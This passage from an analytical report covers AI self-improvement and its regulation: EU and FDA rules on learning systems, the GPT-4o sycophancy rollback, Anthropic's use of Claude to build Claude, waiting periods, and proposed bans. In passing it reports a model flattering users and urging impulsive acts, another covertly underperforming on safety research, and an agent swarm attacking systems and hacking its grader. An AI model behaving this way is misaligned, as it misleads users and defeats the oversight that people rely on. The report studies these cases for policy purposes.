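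It can also be hard to tell which changes are covered. CERRE imagines an employer that regularly retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, each time slightly changing how accurately it judges different groups. Each update might be routine, but together they could produce a system that nobody would have approved at the start. Self-changing agents raise the same problem. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra burden on companies.

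Another of its examples has four AI systems in a hospital. The first estimates how risky an operation will be, and two others use that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate and stays within its approved plan. But the other two were built around the old estimates, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Assessing one product at a time could easily miss this.

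None of these duties has taken effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and is now 2 August 2028 for products under safety law. The regulation left the exception for predetermined changes as it was.

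Systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether continued learning counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, hiring software released to private employers in November 2027 could keep learning for years without meeting Article 15.

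### Planned changes to medical devices

American regulators faced the same problem earlier. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Significant changes generally require another submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed that manufacturers of devices with software that learns could instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when they first apply to sell the device.

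The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, set out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact.

For example, a hypothetical company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It plans to retrain the software twice a year on scans from more hospitals and to add support for two new makes of scanner. Under methods, it states how specialists will label the scans and which scans it will reserve for testing. It also sets the minimum share of strokes an update must detect and the maximum rate of false alarms, and says what it will do if an update fails. Under impact, it considers whether an update could improve results on the new scanners but worsen them on the old ones, and explains how its tests would reveal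 this.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the methods it described. MedPath's *FDA finalizes PCCP guidance for AI-enabled medical devices* explains that these changes don't require a new 510(k) (the usual submission for a device similar to one already on sale) or a supplement to a premarket approval (the stricter route for the riskiest devices). If the company wanted its stroke software to find tumours as well, it would have to apply again.

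Unlike the provider of hiring software in Europe, the manufacturer can't approve its own plan. But it runs the later tests itself, so the arrangement relies on the FDA having chosen the right tests and the company reporting failures honestly.

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, and 96.2% of them came through the 510(k) route, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*. IntuitionLabs also cites another firm's estimate that 10.2% of new clearances in 2025 included a plan. That figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues on 2023 to 2025. They found that most manufacturers did not use plans and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

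There doesn't seem to be a public count of devices that learn in use. The number of change control plans is not a substitute, because a plan may cover updates that the company's staff train and test before sending them to hospitals. Low uptake could mean that manufacturers find the plans too much work, or that they rarely retrain their devices. The FDA also has little experience applying this approach to chatbots. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that, as of September 2026, no device on the list used generative AI or a large language model. The agency intends to extend the approach to devices without AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on change control plans for all medical devices among the agency's priorities for 2026.

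### The GPT-4o update

Neither set of rules covered the best-known failure of a product that learned from its users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. These responses were more serious than empty praise because some people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

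OpenAI retrained GPT-4o from time to time and released the result, rather than letting the model change continuously as people talked to it. The April update was one of several since May 2024. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's use of memory and included fresher data.

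OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A small example shows how this could happen. Let the total reward be

R = (1 − w)P + wU,

where P is the main signal, U is the users' rating and w is the weight on that rating. Suppose that a candid answer scores P = 0.8 and U = 0.6, and a flattering one scores P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. With w = 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. With w = 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Nobody has to reward flattery on purpose, and the users' ratings can be perfectly sincere. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not give the real weights.)

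This loop had an outside check because people supplied the ratings, but those ratings measured whether users liked an answer, not whether it was good for them. The same problem occurred on a much smaller scale with the simulated customer-service agent that learned to give refunds.

OpenAI tested the update before release. Results from its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over their impressions and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

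The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a few days were enough to reach many of them.

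### When approval in advance works

A change control plan would probably not have stopped the update. If OpenAI had sent a regulator a plan to add user ratings to training, with its usual tests as the conditions for release, the update would have passed. The plan might even have made matters worse. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, so a regulator who approved them one at a time would have had no reason to object.

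Advance approval depends on knowing which harms to test for. This is fairly easy for the stroke software because it has one job, it can fail only by missing a stroke or raising a false alarm, and doctors can usually find out later whether it was right. A regulator can set limits on both errors before the first update exists. This is harder for ChatGPT because people use it for many things, including homework, computer code and marriage advice, and these uses change without any decision by the developer. OpenAI says that personal advice had not been a primary focus and was much less common a year earlier, so a plan written then might well have left it out.

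The EU exception has the same problem. It relies on comparing a changed system with the one the provider assessed, but CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. Applying the exception is even harder when these systems can use tools and plan their own actions, because they may enter a high-risk area without anyone deciding to use them there. Agents that save their own notes are an extreme case, since no one can list in advance what they will write.

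Even a diagnostic device needs more than limits on its errors, because it can create a loop like the one in the urn example. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The device flags 100 patients, 40 of whom have it, and doctors perform biopsies only on those 100. The hospital's records then show only the 40 cancers the device found, so it appears to have missed none when it actually missed ten. If the manufacturer retrains the device on these records, it will teach the next version that those ten patients were healthy.

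Someone therefore has to examine patients whom the device did not flag. A random tenth of the other 900 would include only one missed cancer on average, so the manufacturer would have to combine results from many hospitals. This is expensive, but without it the tests in the plan may rest on data that the device has distorted. The plan for any device that learns in use should specify where the test cases come from, and the device should not influence how they are chosen.

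With those additions, approving a range of changes in advance seems a good model for products with a narrow purpose and measurable errors. The manufacturer can improve a device without a new application each time, but has to decide what counts as failure before it has an update it wants to sell. An outside body should approve the range whenever a mistake could do serious harm. The EU rules don't require outside approval for most listed uses. As with self-changing agents, the manufacturer should also compare each version with the one originally approved.

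A regulator could more sensibly approve the process for releasing updates to a general-purpose model than approve each update. OpenAI's reforms are a reasonable start. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates earlier. But these reforms are voluntary, and OpenAI, which made the wrong decision in April, would still decide whether to release the next update. A rule could require the developer to record testers' objections and explain in writing why it overrode them.

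Releasing updates gradually would limit how many people a bad update affects, but it would not be enough alone, because the users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model. Trials would also have to measure something other than approval, such as whether the model still contradicts people who are wrong.

A company can still build a narrow product on a general-purpose model and seek approval for that product alone, but its plan should name the exact version of the model. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model inside a hiring system with a newer one, which could greatly change how accurately the system ranks applicants. Similarly, the model inside a hospital's diagnostic tool should not change overnight because the model's supplier has updated its chatbot.

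## Anthropic's use of Claude to build Claude, and its waiting period

The rules for medical devices and hiring software apply to products that companies sell. Before customers see a new model, its developer can also use it internally to help build the next one. Anthropic published figures on this practice in June 2026. By the end of November, it had decided to wait two weeks before using each leading new model for such work.

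### What Claude did and what people still did

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was a few per cent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The company warns that the last figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Writing code is also only part of the job. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole as

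S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If writing code were half the work (a made-up figure) and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Anthropic has run into this limit, since Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because outside research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

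Claude did best when someone else had set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

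In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success by the share of a gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. If those two scores were 60% and 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

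People still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To test whether Claude was catching up in these decisions, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had made the wrong choice about what to do next. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the person's choice or Claude's was better. It rated Claude's choice better in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

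That is weaker evidence of good judgment than it may seem. The judge already had information showing that the person's choice had turned out badly, so almost any alternative could look wise. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This does suggest that the judge wasn't simply favouring suggestions from models.

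Claude's share of the work kept growing after June. Infobae's October 2026 article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* cites a securities filing by the company for that figure. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% may come from a different way of counting, because Anthropic's June figure left out scripts and experimental code that its leaders had included in their higher estimates.

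In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers leading work, rather than only writing code. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it shares a weakness with other cases of AI grading AI. Even if it is somewhat too high, Claude's share rose quickly over those six months.

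### Claude as a source of training data

None of these figures concerns the data used to train the next Claude. Anthropic has trained models on material they generated themselves since at least 2022, when it published *Constitutional AI*. But *When AI builds itself* covers code, experiments and reviews, and doesn't mention whether Claude writes or grades training data for its successors. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how much of a new Claude's training data came from an older one, or what checks the data passed.

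Claude can influence its successor's training data without writing any of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI companies have for years given their models routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Filtering removes some of the data the next model would have trained on, and Long and Paulo's experiment with random numbers showed that omissions alone can change a model's preferences.

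Hidden traits are less likely to pass to a successor that Anthropic trains from scratch, because the successor's starting weights differ from the old model's. An update that continues training from existing weights doesn't have this protection.

Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Developers may not be able to rely on AI to do the safety research needed to prevent this. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

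### METR's assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

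This is better evidence than Anthropic's productivity figures because it comes from outside the company and concerns how quickly the models improved, not how much code people merged. METR had separately concluded that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration.

The estimate has limits. Claude was already strongest on well-specified tasks, so progress on choosing good research questions may have been slower. Attributing the speed-up to AI is also harder than measuring it, since a company may improve its models faster for other reasons, such as having more computing power. Readers can't fully examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That reason is sensible if acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

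### Thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

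The consequences of crossing such a threshold became less strict in February 2026, when Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. In the third, it no longer promised to stop regardless of what competitors did. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and committed to publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Crossing the threshold therefore gives outsiders more reason to demand an explanation, but doesn't automatically stop training. Amodei described the delays he announced three weeks after the filing as voluntary.

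The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be several months of sustained progress at a rate that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

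Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, likewise has separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it. The first covers models that substantially speed up AI progress compared with its 2020 to 2024 rate. The second covers models that could replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers at a similar cost, and it calls for stronger protection of the model weights.

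All three companies define their thresholds by the speed or automation of research, not by the source of the training data. This fits the difference between self-training and recursive self-improvement (RSI). A model that learns from millions of its own checked answers crosses no threshold if people still run the research at the usual speed. But research speed is hard to measure, especially from outside the company, and any estimate is easy to dispute.

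### The September call to slow down

Jared Kaplan said in 2025 that humanity would face its decision about self-improving AI by 2030. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to think the decision more urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

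According to Amodei, the agents also tried to break into the grader that scored their performance. This is reward hacking outside mathematics problems and coding exercises. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He considered it pointless to slow down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about how advanced systems might deceive or cheat. He argued that researchers could now use the time well, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

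His plan had three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

The heads of several other companies agreed within hours. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a technology newsletter, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers, disagreed, and Washington then dismissed the idea as a hoax. Agreeing in principle was easy, however, because the essay gave no figure for how much anyone should slow down.

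### Two waiting periods

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a law on the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first three are risk assessments, mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth would let safety determine the pace by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security. The fifth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

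Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. Ordinary jobs, such as making calculations run more efficiently on a company's chips, are at one end. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks it may soon be possible but would be dangerous for any company to do. He proposes the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two ends.

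In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes both the legal proposal and what Anthropic will do voluntarily, which differ in length and in other ways.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's own wait |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Who could lengthen it | A qualified agency | Anthropic |
| Models that must wait | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Each model that advances the frontier |
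| What they may not do | Enhance the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models |

The sentences that define the two waits do not mention training data. Read literally, the proposed law would cover it, because a developer whose new model writes or grades examples for a stronger successor is using that model to enhance the successor's capabilities. Anthropic's wording is less clear because it refers to research. Working out a better way to generate mathematics problems is plainly research, but having the model write a million of them with an existing method might count as production. The company could settle this by adding a sentence on whether writing, selecting and grading training data count.

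Much self-training would fall outside both waits, since they begin only when training ends. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned from its own answers during training, so a waiting period of this kind would not have delayed that learning. The older model can also keep writing code and producing data for its successor during the new model's wait. After the deadline, the new model may do the same.

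The new model is allowed to do safety and security work from the first day, as Parekh points out. The exception is sensible, because the newest model may be the best at finding faults in itself. But it leaves a gap, because a more accurate way to detect wrong answers both makes a model safer and provides a better reward for training the next one. If Anthropic lets the new model improve its checkers during the wait, it should keep those checkers out of capability training until the wait is over.

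Under the proposed law, a developer could also use the new model immediately to train smaller ones, because the ban covers only work on future frontier models. Anthropic's version is stricter in this respect because it refers to future AI models in general.

### How much time a wait gains

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point when people can no longer stop it. If nothing at all happens during each 14-day wait, the six waits delay that point by a total of 84 days. He adds that six generations may be a gross overestimate.

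Even this is generous in one respect, because research doesn't stop during the wait. It continues with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, and let w be the length of the wait. As long as the next model takes longer than the wait to develop, it arrives later by

delay = w(1 − 1/g).

If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays its successor by 7 days, which adds up to 42 days over six generations. If each model makes research only 20% faster, the delay is a little over 2 days per generation, or 14 days over six.

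More detailed modelling gives similar results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the research group he writes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

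| Wait | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland describes his figures as medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that a company applies the wait to every improvement. Since both analyses rely on the same model, their agreement adds little. But the numbers are small because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest one, and that reason doesn't depend on the details. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could make a great difference, and neither version of the wait would add close to that much time.

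Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The comparison is better than the totals suggest, because a fixed wait barely slows today's development but would slow a runaway loop considerably. Suppose again that each model doubles the speed of research, so that a 14-day wait adds 7 days. That is an increase of about 2% if the next generation would otherwise take 300 days to develop, but 70% if it would take only 10. The wait would also give people some time to notice that the loop was running away.

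Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The postponement may still be worthwhile for other reasons. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

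### Why Anthropic won't wait longer alone

Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Competition is the obvious explanation. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The Straits Times also cites investor pressure as a factor. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement, though they rose about 8% on the day.

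In June, Anthropic had argued that if one company stops, another takes the lead, and the world is no closer to an agreement. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Checking this would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued could gain the lead. Amodei also rejects a general halt. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits for medicine and science, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

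Häggström rejects the reasoning altogether. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. That conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts his estimate of the danger. But if the danger depends largely on who builds the technology, as Amodei thinks, a cautious company that drops out may make things worse.

Much therefore depends on whether Anthropic's example makes other companies safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also pushes others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example without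 being in front, though less effectively. This concession weakens the case for staying in the lead whatever the consequences. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, which is some sign of influence. But a company gives up much less by supporting rules for everyone than by waiting on its own.

Lifland takes a position between the two. He welcomes the 14 days, partly as practice for longer waits, but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If China's leaders were determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

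Competition is a stronger reason to reject a 60-day wait than to choose exactly 14 days. By Lifland's estimate, a company that waited 60 days or more each time would reach fully automated research about two months later, which is comparable to the gap between the leading companies. A 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks. Anthropic could probably accept a somewhat longer delay, and Amodei says the period may grow.

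The checks made during the wait matter at least as much as its length. Anthropic's promise ends on a set date, even if someone has found a problem with the new model. It would offer more protection if the model had to pass a safety test before working on its successor, with 14 days as the minimum wait. Two weeks should be long enough for the test to include the spare-copy trial for hidden traits suggested earlier. METR's staff, who already have access to the company's internal work, could review the test and check the records to confirm that the new model had produced no training data for its successor during the wait.

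## Proposals to ban or license self-improving AI

Anthropic can shorten or drop its two-week wait at any time, because no law requires it. Scientists proposed a firmer limit much earlier. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Beijing setting out five "red lines" for AI. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems that are equally or more capable. The others concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people.

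The statement is not binding, but its wording is useful. It limits what a system is able to do, so a developer could comply by denying an agent access to its own weights and to the software that starts training runs. It also requires a person's assistance as well as approval, which seems to rule out a loop that someone approves once and never checks again. The signatories did not say how much assistance is enough, so it is unclear whether the statement allows ordinary self-training, in which people usually set up the loop and then let it run for days.

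### Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

The closest American proposal comes from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. In late September 2026, he gave the business news channel CNBC a summary of a bill he planned to introduce, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes what the summary contained. Reporters were working from the summary, so the bill's exact definitions were not yet known.

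The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency has approved the activity. The ban on changing controls is much easier to apply, since an inspector can list the files and permissions that govern shutdown and check whether the model can edit them. Applying the ban on recursive self-improvement requires a definition of the term, and Stan reports none.

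A new federal agency would grant the approvals. It would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would write safety rules, audit the most advanced models and license both training and deployment. The training licence matters most here because self-training mostly happens before deployment. The agency would also regulate advanced chips and set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

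Independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report directly to the agency. This resembles METR's access at Anthropic, except that a law would require it. Khanna says he drew on advice from safety nonprofits including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research.

Criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Stan mentions no criminal penalty for running a banned self-improvement loop inside a company. An employee who ran one with all logging on and never released the resulting model might therefore commit no crime, although the company could presumably lose its licence. If the final text has this gap, Khanna should close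 it, because a self-improving system could do harm before anyone deploys it.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. The bill focuses more on what an AI system can do than on how its developer made it. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently ban building or deploying systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

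An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It included any system that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say the best models already meet that description. The summary also lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for a person and, for a company, the "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolving it.

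A separate part of the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

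The threshold has little to do with self-training. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in training a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. With 15 trillion tokens, as in Meta's third Llama, C reaches 10²⁵ at about 110 billion weights. A model with 7 billion weights, the size in many of the self-training experiments, would need about 240 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's published figures for the base model of R1-Zero are 37 billion weights in use per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a third of the threshold. Its reinforcement learning probably added less than 1% to that. The pause would therefore have missed the best-known example of a model that taught itself to reason, but it would cover a larger model trained entirely on human text.

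The bill does refer to self-modification, though accounts of it differ. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would lead to closer scrutiny rather than a ban. A ban could make an ordinary coding agent illegal if it can edit its own tools. It could also cover almost any chatbot, since almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user tells it to.

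Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. British lawmakers have proposed a similar ban on superintelligent AI, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, is working with legislators in other countries on further proposals.

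### What world leaders and campaigners have asked for

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and United Nations members to explore creating an international institution.

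The call does not mention self-improvement or training data. The closest it comes is suggesting that the new institution could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". One threshold could concern AI that does AI research, but the signatories don't name any. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China have the most advanced models.

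Campaigners have been more specific. AI Safety Connect issued a *Statement on RSI 2026*, and the Future of Life Institute replied directly to the leaders. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the leaders' call as a first step and urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for the same. Unlike Khanna, Brakel doesn't say who would decide that the research was finished. A limit that relies on pressure would probably last only as long as companies agreed with it.

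### Testing the wording

The table applies the Beijing red line and the two American bills to the kinds of training described in the earlier sections. It omits the leaders' call, which would forbid none of that training. Brakel's request would raise the same difficulty as Khanna's bill because both depend on what "recursive" means.

| | Beijing red line | Khanna's bill | Sanders and Casar's bill |
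|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Go | Unclear: people start the run but then give no help | Probably not | No: too little computing |
| Training on checked answers | Unclear, for the same reason | Only if better weights alone count as self-improvement | Paused above 10²⁵ operations |
| Self-grading | Unclear, but people help even less | As for checked answers | Paused above 10²⁵ operations |
| Agent that changes itself | Yes, unless a person approves and helps | Yes, if it can change its objectives, containment or shutdown controls; otherwise unclear | Possibly, if modifying its own functions is grounds for a ban |
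| Model that builds its successor | Yes, unless people approve and help | Yes, if it does so repeatedly | Paused above 10²⁵ operations; banned if the successor is superintelligent |

Khanna's wording could ban too much or too little, depending on how recursive self-improvement (RSI) is defined. If RSI means any model getting better by training on its own output for more than one round, the ban covers almost every modern reasoning model and, in principle, AlphaGo Zero. If it means only a loop with no people in it, a company could keep one engineer to press a button before each round and argue that the ban doesn't apply. Anthropic's current practice would also be allowed under this definition, because people there still direct the research.

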